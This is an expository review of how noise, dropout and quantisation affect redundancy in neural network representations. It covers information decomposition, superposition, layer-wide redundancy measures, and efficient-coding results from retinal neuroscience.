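# How Noise, Dropout and Limited Precision Shape Redundancy in Neural Representations

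## Redundant, compact and distributed codes, and how they are measured

A neural network is redundant when it stores the same information in more than one place. A network that holds a signal in one number loses the signal if that number is corrupted. A network that holds it in twenty numbers can lose several and still keep the signal, but it uses space that could have held other signals. Engineers have long faced this trade-off when sending messages over unreliable lines, and neuroscientists study how nerve cells handle it. In artificial networks, the balance shifts with random noise in the internal signals, with dropout (a training method that switches parts off at random) and with arithmetic that keeps only a few bits per number. Redundancy also affects what an experimenter learns by removing part of a network, because the removal may change nothing if a second copy remains.

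### Units, features and directions

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. Each position in that list is a unit, so a layer of 2,048 units represents every input as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a picture contains a dog's snout or that a text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a feature as a direction in that space. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ (each a list with one entry per unit) and are present in amounts x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. What counts as a feature is less settled. They consider several definitions and use one they admit is slightly circular: a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate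 a unit.

A feature's direction can lie along a single unit or combine hundreds of them. In a layer where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, features are more likely to line up with individual units. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for units of this kind. Where there is no such function, as in word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words), rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights would leave every output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect an individual unit to correspond to a feature.

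Additive noise is a random value added to each activation, and its size does not depend on the activation. Dropout sets each unit to zero with probability p during training, so its noise grows with the activation. For example, dropping a unit changes its activation by 10 if it was at 10, but only by 0.1 if it was at 0.1. Quantisation rounds weights or activations to a coarse grid so that they can be stored in few bits; two bits allow four values. In ablation, an experimenter replaces the output of a component in a trained network with zero, an average or its value on another input, and observes what changes.

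### One bit in two units

Let S be a fair coin flip, and let two units, X₁ and X₂, each hold a 0 or a 1. The units can store S in several ways.

| Code | X₁ holds | X₂ holds | If X₁ is lost | If X₂ is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | S | S | S survives | S survives |
| One unit | S | always 0 | S is gone | S survives |
| Parity (XOR) | a second coin flip, K | 1 if K and S differ, otherwise 0 | S is gone | S is gone |

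In the parity code, a decoder that reads both units can work out S by checking whether they differ. Either unit alone gives no information about S, because it agrees with S only half the time, as a random guess would.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, built a general method on these cases, partial information decomposition (PID). The copy holds redundant information about S, because each unit carries it on its own. The one-unit code holds unique information, which only X₁ has. The parity code holds synergistic information, which appears only when someone reads the units together. To put amounts on these, write I(X; S) for the mutual information between X and S, the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about S. Then

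I(X₁; S) = Red + U₁

I(X₂; S) = Red + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; S) = Red + U₁ + U₂ + Syn

For the copy the left-hand sides are 1, 1 and 1 bit, and Red = 1. For the one-unit code they are 1, 0 and 1, and U₁ = 1. For parity they are 0, 0 and 1, and Syn = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives the information lost when X₁ is removed, which is U₁ + Syn. The redundant part cancels, so removing a single unit never reveals it. The synergistic part is included in the loss from removing either unit. The two single-unit losses sum to 0 bits for the copy, 1 for the one-unit code and 2 for the parity code, although each code holds exactly one bit.

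### The missing fourth equation

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) maps the values that remain possible when no term may be negative. The difference Red − Syn always equals the co-information, I(X₁; S) + I(X₂; S) − I(X₁, X₂; S), so redundancy and synergy can only rise or fall together. Redundancy must lie between the co-information (or zero, if the co-information is negative) and the smaller of I(X₁; S) and I(X₂; S). For the copy, one-unit and parity codes, this interval is a single point, so all nonnegative measures agree. For most codes, the interval is wider. Suppose S is 1 only when both units are 1, an AND gate with fair inputs. Each unit then carries 0.311 bits about S, and the pair carries 0.811. The redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and published measures give values at both ends and in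 between.

The disagreement extends to the arrangement that matters most when units are noisy. Suppose each of two units copies S with a 10% error rate, so that it carries 0.531 bits about S. If both units always make the same mistakes, the pair carries no more information than one unit. If their mistakes are independent, the pair carries 0.742 bits, because agreement between the units is evidence that both are right. The bounds that Van Santen and colleagues give place the redundant part of those 0.742 bits between 0.320 and 0.531 bits. At the low end, each unit also has 0.211 bits of unique information. At the high end, neither unit has any unique information, and there are 0.211 bits of synergy. The mutual informations alone do not determine where in this range the redundancy falls.

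Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, fill the gap with two different functions and check that their findings agree. For a target Y, the minimum-mutual-information function (MMI) sets Red = min(I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)). The other, I_min, comes from Williams and Beer. It takes the minimum separately for each outcome y of the target and then averages:

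I_min = Σ p(y) · min over i of I(Xᵢ; Y = y)

Both functions compare how much information the sources carry, regardless of whether it is the same information. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, show the problem with two independent coin flips and a target that is the pair of them. The flips share no information, yet I_min gives a redundancy of 1 bit. MMI gives the same answer, since it takes the minimum and each flip carries 1 bit about the pair. Harder and colleagues propose an extra rule, the identity property, which says that when the target is just the two sources together, their redundancy must equal the mutual information between them, which is zero for the coin flips.

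This matters because Proca and colleagues use the whole next layer as their target, and two units may well carry information about different parts of it. Since both functions have the same flaw, their agreement provides only limited reassurance.

The other obstacle is that the number of terms grows super-exponentially with the number of units, so Proca and colleagues average over pairs, in networks with ten units per layer. Researchers have since applied PID to large language models, for example in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), where the full decomposition is also infeasible. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a calculation over every pair of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Pairwise calculations miss information that is only available from three or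 more units together. For example, if S is the parity of three units, every pair carries zero bits about it. For their simpler tasks, Proca and colleagues also sorted the continuous activations into bins before counting. The choice of bins is another decision in the method, although they report consistent results across settings.

### Distributed, redundant, polysemantic, superposed

A code is distributed if each feature involves many units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the idea in neural networks to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. A feature with copies in several units is therefore distributed, but a distributed feature need not have copies. In the parity code, for example, S involves both units, and losing either one destroys it.

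A rotation gives a less contrived case. Two features stored in two units, one each, can be rotated by 45 degrees so that, up to a scale factor, one unit holds f₁ − f₂ and the other f₁ + f₂. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the two directions stay at right angles and that rotating back restores the original code. If the features are independent fair bits, the difference reveals f₁ only when the two bits differ, and the sum reveals it only when they agree. Each unit therefore carries half a bit about f₁, but exactly one of them reveals it on any given input, so losing either unit removes half a bit. The co-information is zero, yet MMI assigns half a bit to redundancy and half a bit to synergy, so a high MMI redundancy score can result from spreading alone.

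The rotated units are also polysemantic, meaning that each responds to multiple unrelated features. Researchers very often observe this in real networks. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to automatically label the neurons of the language model GPT-2, in which short explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons.

Superposition is one explanation of that observation. A layer of n units can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can have vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use them. They trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were often present together, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.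 This arrangement causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours.

Shi and colleagues adopt a stricter definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Their smallest example has two independent features, each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and a single unit that holds h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value means that f₁ is on, and a negative value means that f₂ is on. The decoder errs only when both are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are, so whether two features fit in one unit depends partly on the decoder.

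A code like this is compact. It uses very little capacity per feature and has little redundancy, so removing the unit removes both features. Superposition and redundancy thus compete for the same units, but a layer of only three units can contain both if two hold copies of f₁ and the third holds f₂ − f₃.

If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons do not prove that features outnumber neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes besides rotation: features so correlated that one unit represents both, and computations that need mixtures of features. For instance, a network can multiply x by y using the squares of x + y and x − y, and its units will look polysemantic to anyone who expects to find x and y. Polysemanticity can also arise by accident. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work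 by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights, regularisation or noise put several features on one neuron early in training. Further training then reinforces the overlap, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Usage varies across the literature. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) contrasts monosemantic, polysemantic and superposition codes, and in its scheme the polysemantic code is the one that can recover from dropout. Redundancy is what makes this recovery possible, since the rotated pair is also polysemantic but recovers nothing.

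### Measures for a whole layer

PID needs a target and, in practice, pairs. The other measures in use take in a layer at once, and each leaves something out.

Marshall and Kirchner borrow their measure from neuroscience. They record a layer's activations on many inputs, compute the covariance matrix (how strongly each pair of units varies together) and list its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the layer's main directions of variation, from largest to smallest. Four units that all copy one feature give eigenvalues in the ratio 4, 0, 0, 0, while four independent units of equal variance give 1, 1, 1, 1. Steeper decay therefore suggests more redundancy. Real spectra fall between these extremes, and Marshall and Kirchner fit them with a power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^α and a more negative α means a steeper fall. In an image network that they trained without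 dropout, α started just below −1, rose above −1 in the middle layers and ended at −1 or lower. The fit is poor in the late layers, where the spectrum looks more like a step. They interpret the step as a sign of error correction. If they are right, the exponent is least reliable in the layers with the most redundancy.

A deeper limitation of eigenvalues is that they do not change when the space rotates. If one unit carries S and the other is silent, the spectrum is the same as when both carry S/√2, but losing one unit can destroy S only in the first case. Covariance also captures only linear relations. If two units hold independent bits and a third holds their parity, no two of the three are correlated, so the spectrum is flat, as it would be for a code with no redundancy. Yet if any one unit fails, the other two determine its value exactly. A steep spectrum may also mean only that one feature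 has a much larger amplitude than the rest.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features instead. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations using only a few features at a time from a long list of candidates. Feature i's share, pᵢ, is its total activation over many inputs divided by the total for all features. The entropy of these shares is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the number of effective features is F = exp(H(p)). Eight equally used features have H = ln 8 and F = 8. In a layer of N = 4 units, this gives F/N = 2, meaning the layer represents twice as many features as its units could hold without interference. If one of the eight features accounts for half of the total activation and the others share the rest equally, F drops to about 5.3.

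In 100 toy models that compressed 20 known features into 5 units, the autoencoder's estimate correlated at 0.94 with reference values taken from the models' weights. In other networks the true features are unknown, and the estimate depends on the settings. When Bereska and colleagues enlarged the list of candidate features under a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing because single features split into fragments. With a stronger penalty, it levelled off. The formula also treats features as independent contributors. Bereska and colleagues advise comparing networks under identical settings and not taking F as a literal count. The autoencoder also gives a feature one entry whether its direction covers one unit or fifty, so F measures how much a layer holds but not how redundantly the layer holds it.

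A more direct test is to throw units away and see whether the rest suffice. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, freeze a trained image network, pick units at random from its last layer before the output, train a fresh linear classifier on those units alone and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier on the full layer. Let f be the smallest number of units that reaches, on average over random picks, a fraction δ of the full accuracy. Their measure is

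DR = 1 − f/N

or the share of units that one can discard. For ResNet50, a standard image network, a random 20% of 2,048 units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a task with ten classes.

DR depends on the task as well as the layer. With δ = 0.9, the same 2,048 units of ResNet50 had a DR of 0.90 on CIFAR10 and 0.20 on a set of 102 kinds of flower. DR also fell markedly when Nanda and colleagues retrained networks with a narrower layer. They found that k random units did about as well as the layer's top k principal components, provided k was large enough. This suggests that a low-dimensional signal is spread over many units, which doesn't require exact copies. Training methods that decorrelate units barely changed DR, so correlation between units is not a safe substitute for measuring it. Because the classifier is linear and newly trained, it misses information encoded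 as a parity of units, but it can exploit information that the network's own later layers would never use.

The remaining measure keeps the network's later layers in place. Proca and colleagues rank the units of a layer by their average synergy with the others, set them to zero one after another from either end of the ranking, and record accuracy without retraining. If the accuracy curve is flat, the network can do without those units, but a steep curve is harder to interpret. Suppose the next layer adds up two copies of S and responds only if the total exceeds 1.5. If one copy is set to zero, the total never exceeds 1, so the output is wrong whenever S is 1, although the other copy still holds the whole bit. The curve also depends on the order of removal, and ablation has other problems, such as later components that compensate for the loss.

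### What duplication does to each measure

Four units can store four independent fair bits, one in each unit. They can instead store only two of the bits, f₁ and f₂, twice each, with f₁ in units 1 and 2 and f₂ in units 3 and 4. We assume that an autoencoder finds the true features and that a later layer can work from either copy.

| Measure | Four features, one unit each | Two features, two units each |
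|---|---|---|
| Redundancy about f₁ in units 1 and 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Eigenvalues, in multiples of one feature's variance | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| Effective features F | 4 | 2 |
| F/N | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy on f₁ from two random units | 75% | 92% |
| Features lost with one unit | 1 | 0 |

The accuracies follow from counting the possible pairs of units. With one unit per feature, a random pair has a one-in-two chance of including the unit that holds f₁, and the classifier guesses when that unit is missing. With two units per feature, only one of the six possible pairs misses f₁.

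Redundancy has gone up and F has gone down because the copies replaced other features. Bereska and colleagues propose the same explanation for networks trained with dropout, where they find fewer effective features and Proca and colleagues find more redundancy.

The account depends on the layer being full. If the four features have eight units, each feature can have a second copy without displacing another. F stays at 4, and F/N is 0.5 whether the four extra units hold copies or nothing. A fall in F also doesn't establish duplication. If the four-unit layer drops two features and leaves their units idle, F falls from 4 to 2 as in the table, but accuracy on f₁ from two random units stays at 75%.

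## Why noisy neurons should sometimes carry the same signal

Whether a second copy of a feature is worth the space it takes depends on how unreliable the units are. Neuroscientists worked out much of this relationship because neurons are noisy and respond differently when the same eye sees the same picture twice. Efficient coding, the study of how sensory neurons should use their limited capacity, began with an argument against redundancy.

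### Barlow's proposal

Sensory relays are groups of cells that pass signals from the sense organs towards the brain. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, the physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) proposed that they recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. He defined redundancy as the share of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. This is broader than the redundant information of PID, because a neuron that hardly ever fires has unused capacity even if no other neuron duplicates its signal.

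Barlow's example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. In each short interval, a fibre carries one impulse or none. Suppose that both inputs are silent 80% of the time, both fire 12% of the time, A fires alone 7% of the time and B fires alone 1% of the time. Barlow's rule assigns the most common input pattern to the output with the fewest impulses, which is silence, and the rarest to the output with the most, which is an impulse in both fibres. In one code that follows this rule, Y fires whenever B does, and X fires whenever A and B differ. This code reduces the average number of impulses per interval from 0.32 to 0.21 and loses no information, because each of the four input patterns still has its own output.

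The saving makes the message more fragile. When A and B fire together, the recoded message is a single impulse in Y, and if that impulse is lost, the output looks like silence. In the original fibres, if one impulse were lost, the other would remain. Barlow did not deny that neurons are noisy, but he assumed noiseless pathways because he thought noise would obscure the issue at that stage. He also expected the reduction in redundancy to stop somewhere. He wrote that once the nervous system has edited its newspaper, it must print and distribute it, which increases redundancy.

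### Noise before the neuron and noise after it

The theory in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing* (Atick and Redlich, 1990) is equivalent to Barlow's when there is no noise, but leads to very different strategies when there is. The review *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) explains that the strategies differ because redundancy distinguishes signal from noise. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so a point that differs from all its neighbours may well be an error. Such errors are harder to detect in a code that removes this similarity.

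It matters where the noise enters. Input noise is already in the signal when it reaches the neuron, such as noise from the random arrival of photons in dim light. Output noise comes from the neuron itself. *A theory of maximizing sensory information* (van Hateren, 1992) includes both kinds of noise and calculates which filter gets the most information through a channel with a limited range of responses. The calculation splits an image into components ranging from broad patterns to fine detail. In natural images, the broad patterns have most of the power.

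The best filter reduces redundancy when the signal is clear and increases it when the signal is poor. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, the best power gain for each component is inversely proportional to its power. A component with 100 times the power of another gets a hundredth of the gain, so the two leave the filter equally strong. This is called whitening, and in the eye it corresponds to lateral inhibition, in which activity in neighbouring cells reduces a cell's response. When the signal is weak, the best gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the component's power, so a component with 100 times the power of another gets ten times the gain and leaves the filter with 1,000 times the power. This corresponds to pooling, in which each cell adds up input from a wider area and so overlaps more with its neighbours.

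In a later paper, *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (1992), Atick and Redlich applied the same reasoning to the retina, where the need to suppress input noise limits how far whitening can go. The solution is often summarized as two stages, a filter that removes input noise followed by whitening to protect against output noise. Doi points out in *Diversity of efficient coding solutions for a population of noisy linear neurons* that this is only an approximation, and that it misses how the redundancy of the optimal code depends on the level of output noise.

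### Two signals and two noisy neurons

A smaller problem with two neurons shows when they should start to repeat each other. A signal has two independent components, x₁ with variance a and x₂ with a smaller variance b. Each neuron transmits a weighted sum of the components and adds independent noise of variance N. A neuron's signal power is the variance of its output before the noise, and the two neurons have total signal power P, with P₁ going to x₁ and P₂ to x₂. The aim is to reconstruct both components with the smallest mean squared error.

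Suppose first that one neuron transmits only x₁, multiplied by a gain g, so that P₁ = g²a. The best linear estimate of x₁ from its output has an error of a/(1 + P₁/N). With no power, the error is a, because the decoder can only guess the average. With P₁ = N, it is half of that. Adding the same expression for the weaker component gives the total error:

E = a/(1 + P₁/N) + b/(1 + P₂/N)

A little extra power on the stronger component reduces E at the rate (a/N)/(1 + P₁/N)², so each further increase helps less. If all the power is already there, the rate has fallen to (a/N)/(1 + P/N)². The first bit of power on the weaker component would reduce E at the rate b/N. Moving power to it pays only if b/N is the larger of the two, which means

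P/N > √(a/b) − 1

Above this threshold, the best split makes the two rates equal, so that (1 + P₁/N)/(1 + P₂/N) = √(a/b).

With a = 4, b = 1 and N = 1, the threshold is P = 1. At P = 0.5, all the power should go to the stronger component. The error is then 4/1.5 + 1 ≈ 3.67, compared with 4.0 for an equal split. At P = 4, the best split gives 3 to the stronger component and 1 to the weaker, with an error of 4/4 + 1/2 = 1.5.

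At a total power of P = 0.5, one neuron could carry the stronger component, x₁, using all the power, or both could carry it using 0.25 each. If both carry it, the decoder can add their outputs. Compared with one neuron using 0.25, this doubles the signal's amplitude and so quadruples its power, but only doubles the power of the independent noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is then the same as for one neuron using 0.5, so the error is 3.67 either way. But if neither neuron can use more than 0.25, both must carry x₁ to reach that error.

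Noise determines whether the weaker component is worth coding, while the stronger one may need a copy because each neuron's power is limited. Without that limit, a neuron could amplify its signal until the noise no longer mattered. Artificial networks can do this when training adds noise of a fixed size, but amplification doesn't help against dropout, because dropout noise grows with the signal.

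In *A Theoretical Analysis of Robust Coding over Noisy Overcomplete Channels*, Doi, Balcan and Lewicki solved the problem for any number of neurons M, each with the same power limit. If γ² is the ratio of signal power to noise power in one neuron, then P/N = Mγ², and the threshold becomes γ² = (√(a/b) − 1)/M. The threshold falls as M grows, so adding neurons can make it better to stop repeating a single signal. If γ² = 0.25 in the example, up to four neurons should all carry the stronger component, but with five or more it is worth including the weaker one. With eight neurons, the best code has an error of 2.25, compared with 2.33 if all eight carry only the stronger component.

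The neurons' signals are still correlated above the threshold. At P = 4, with power split equally between the neurons, one transmits a mixture of the two components and the other transmits the same mixture with the sign of the weaker component reversed. The correlation between their signals is (P₁ − P₂)/P, or 0.5. It falls as power increases, but never below 1/3 in this example.

Doi and colleagues also tested the principle on 8-by-8-pixel blocks of an image, with each unit limited to one bit. Two standard image codes, independent component analysis and wavelets, had reconstruction errors of 32.5% and 34.8%. A code designed for the noise had an error of 3.8% with 64 units, one per pixel, and 0.6% with 512.

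Two neurons that carry the same signal may carry little redundant information. If the signal and noise are Gaussian (bell-shaped), each neuron in the P = 0.5 example carries 0.16 bits about x₁, and the pair carries 0.29. The co-information is only 0.03 bits, and the redundancy can be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.16 bits. When readings are this noisy, a second one is almost as useful as the first. If each neuron's signal power is three times its noise power, each carries 1 bit and the pair carries 1.40, so the co-information rises to 0.60 bits.

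### Maximising information instead of minimising error

For Gaussian signals, the two neurons transmit at most

I = ½ log₂(1 + P₁/N) + ½ log₂(1 + P₂/N)

bits. The variances a and b do not appear, so the most informative split is always equal. The table continues the example with a = 4, b = 1 and N = 1.

| Total power P | Split for least error | Error | Bits | Split for most information | Error | Bits |
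|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 3.67 | 0.29 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.33 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2 and 2 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 7 and 3 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 5 and 5 | 0.83 | 2.58 |

If the aim is to maximize information, the two neurons in this example never carry the same signal, however noisy they are. Doi and colleagues proved more generally that, for Gaussian data and as many neurons as components, information is greatest when the neurons' signals are uncorrelated. Halving the uncertainty about the weak component gains as many bits as halving it about the strong one, although it removes only a quarter as much squared error. The choice of aim therefore depends on what the signal is for. Tkačik and Bialek (2014) observe in *Information processing in living systems* that bits may not all be equally valuable to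 an organism.

Input noise can make repetition worthwhile again, even when the goal is to maximise information. Suppose each component arrives with noise of variance 1. The stronger component is then 80% signal by variance, and the weaker one only 50%. If the neurons' limited power must also cover the incoming noise, half the power used on the weaker component transmits noise. Maximising van Hateren's expression for information with these numbers shows that all the power should go to the stronger component until P reaches about 0.46. If each neuron has its own power limit, both should carry that component, as before. But both copies now include the same input noise, so averaging them cannot remove it.

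### Neurons with thresholds

The neurons so far have been linear, but many real neurons stay nearly silent until the stimulus crosses a threshold. A simple model has two neurons, each of which should output 1 when the stimulus exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise. The stimulus is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and noise flips each output independently with some probability. Different thresholds let the pair distinguish three ranges of the stimulus, while equal thresholds make the second neuron a copy of the first. The following values come from maximising the mutual information.

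| Chance of a flip | Best thresholds | Bits with the best thresholds | Bits with both at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 and 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.37 and 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Without noise, sharing a threshold wastes more than a third of the available information. At a 30% flip rate, it wastes about 2%, and a shared threshold carries more information than thresholds at 0.33 and 0.67, which together carry 0.21 bits. In this model, the best thresholds gradually move closer together as noise increases and meet only when the outputs are completely random.

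In *Critical and maximally informative encoding between neural populations in the retina*, Kastner, Baccus and Sharpee (2015) modelled two groups of neurons whose thresholds are blurred by noise. The groups transmit the most information by sharing a threshold when noise is above a critical level, and by having different thresholds when it is below that level. They used this result to explain why the salamander retina has two types of OFF cell (which respond to dimming) that detect the same feature with different thresholds, while its ON cells (which respond to brightening) are not divided this way.

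Tkačik and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal population coding by noisy spiking neurons*, studied interactions between neurons rather than thresholds. When noise was low, the most informative interactions counteracted the correlations that the stimulus produced. When noise was high, they reinforced those correlations and made the code more redundant. Maximising information can therefore produce repetition in these models, so the equal split in the linear example is not a general result of maximising information.

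A model's assumptions can also rule out repetition. In *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli*, Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva (2023) allow response curves of any rising or falling shape and many kinds of noise. They find that the maximum information does not depend on how the population divides into ON and OFF cells, although an equal division needs the fewest impulses. But they assume that no two neurons are sensitive to the same range of the stimulus, so their results can't show when two neurons should share a range.

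### Redundancy in the retina

Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005), in *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, measured how much the information carried by real neurons overlaps. They showed film clips of natural scenes to salamander retinas and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. For each pair of cells, they divided the co-information about the stimulus by the information in the less informative cell. This ratio is 0% if the cells carry independent information and 100% if one cell's information is entirely contained in the other's.

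Across 1,838 pairs of cells, redundancy reached about 50% for some neighbours, but most pairs were nearly independent. But small overlaps with many cells add up. Puchalla and colleagues estimated that a typical cell had more than 5% redundancy with 114 ± 11 others within half a millimetre. Summing these overlaps, they estimated that the information in one cell appeared about 11 times over in the others. This figure drops to 6 if only pairs above 10% are counted. It also assumes a particular density of cells and treats the total overlap as a sum over pairs. They checked this with a simple model, in which 100 neurons with 10% redundancy in every pair carried about as much information as ten independent ones.

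Natural scenes are repetitive, so some of the overlap could come from the stimulus. Flickering checkerboards have almost none of that repetition but produced nearly the same total overlap, 10.8, so most of it must come from how the retina is wired. When the whole screen flickered in unison, giving every cell the same input, redundancy averaged 31% among the pairs where it was significant and never exceeded 80%. Puchalla and colleagues attribute the gap below 100% to noise and to differences between cells. Noise alone can produce a large gap. In the linear example, two exact copies of a signal have a redundancy of only 18% when each neuron's signal power is a quarter of its noise power, and 60% when it is three times the noise power.

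These measurements show that the retina is redundant, but not that noise is the reason. A direct test would vary the noise, for example by dimming the light, and check whether the overlap changes as the theory predicts. Puchalla and colleagues suggest studying this and say the redundancy may serve no useful purpose.

Barlow had changed his mind by then. *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001) argues that the original hypothesis was right to draw attention to redundancy but wrong to emphasise compression. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons. Later stages cannot create information about the stimulus, so if capacity grows, the unused share must grow too. This unused capacity is redundancy in Barlow's broad sense, and it could arise because the extra neurons are mostly silent as well as because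 they hold copies.

Barlow wanted this redundancy mainly because an animal has to learn how often things happen, which is difficult if each neuron takes part in representing many different things. Ten binary neurons can give 1,024 situations distinct patterns, but in the simpler of two models he cites, counting each situation reliably takes roughly 1,024 neurons. He acknowledged that redundancy also helps to correct errors from noisy neurons, but set that aside as a separate problem.

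### Where repetition stops helping

Averaging removes noise only to the extent that the neurons' errors are independent. Real neurons often fluctuate together when the stimulus stays the same, and neuroscientists call this noise correlation. Suppose n neurons carry the same signal, each with noise of variance 1, and every pair has noise correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

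[n + n(n − 1)r]/n² = r + (1 − r)/n

With r = 0.1, ten neurons reduce the variance to 0.19, compared with 0.10 if their noise were independent. A hundred neurons reduce it to 0.109, and no number of neurons can reduce it below the 0.1 that ten independent neurons would achieve.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the pattern of noise that imposes such a ceiling when neurons respond differently to the stimulus. Let f′ be the list of how much each neuron's average response changes when the stimulus changes slightly. The harmful noise moves all the responses together in exactly these proportions, so it looks just like a real change in the stimulus. If Σ₀ is the covariance of the remaining noise, the full covariance is

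Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

where ε is the strength of the harmful part. Let I₀ be the precision, or inverse squared error, that the best local linear estimate would have without that part. The actual precision is I = I₀/(1 + εI₀), which can never exceed 1/ε. The formula for averaging is the special case in which all the neurons respond alike.

Input noise has this effect. A random error in the stimulus with variance ε shifts every neuron's response just as a true change would, and later neurons cannot undo it. The resulting correlations can be tiny. If ε = 0.001 and each neuron would otherwise contribute a precision of 1, the correlation between any two neurons is about 0.001. A hundred neurons then have a combined precision of 91 instead of 100, but 10,000 neurons have a combined precision of only 909 instead of 10,000. An experimenter who recorded from a few dozen cells and found almost no correlation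 might wrongly conclude that precision would keep growing with the population.

### When noise correlations help

Noise correlations can also improve a code. If one neuron's response rises with the stimulus and another's falls, a decoder subtracts one from the other, and the noise they share cancels. If their noise has correlation r, the variance of the resulting estimate is (1 − r)/2. For r = 0.1 this is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for independent noise. If both neurons respond to the stimulus in the same way, the variance is (1 + r)/2, or 0.55.

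Two neurons' signal correlation is the similarity between their average responses to the stimulus. In *The sign rule and beyond*, Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013) proved a general rule: if noise and signal correlations have opposite signs in every pair, the population encodes the stimulus better than it would with independent noise. The converse holds only for very weak noise correlations. Stronger ones can help even when some pairs break the rule, and under some conditions they cancel the noise completely.

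In theory, correlated noise can greatly reduce coding errors. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2013), in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, modelled two pools of neurons, each preferring one of two stimuli. In populations of fewer than 100 neurons, positive correlations of 0.01 to 0.03 reduced the rate of confusion between the stimuli by a factor of more than 10²⁰. This requires the correlation between the pools to be slightly stronger than the correlation within them, so that the noise mostly raises or lowers both pools together and preserves the difference between them. Noise in the stimulus itself would still keep the error above some minimum, because it changes that difference.

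Many neighbouring neurons have positive signal and noise correlations, a combination that should be harmful under the sign rule. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, found that it becomes beneficial when the noise correlation is strong enough. For example, two Gaussian neurons with a signal correlation of 0.5 and equal signal and noise power carry 0.95 bits with independent noise, 0.94 with a noise correlation of 0.2 and 1.06 with a noise correlation of 0.6. The noise correlation starts to help above about 0.36. Shared noise makes the sum of the two responses noisier but their difference less noisy, and the difference carries information whenever the neurons are not identical.

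In recordings from rat retinas, noise correlations were similar for every stimulus, but they generally reduced the information about flickering checkerboards and increased it for moving disks. Mahuas and colleagues name one exception to their result, a pair of neurons with a signal correlation of exactly 1. Such neurons gain least from shared noise because they carry identical signals, so the difference between their responses contains no signal that the noise correlation could make clearer.

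Later stages of processing add their own noise, and a code that carries more information may lose it more easily. Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2016), in *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, compared two model populations of 100 neurons with the same average responses, the same information and nearly the same variability, but different patterns of noise correlations. When they added further noise to the outputs, the population with information-limiting correlations kept much more of its information.

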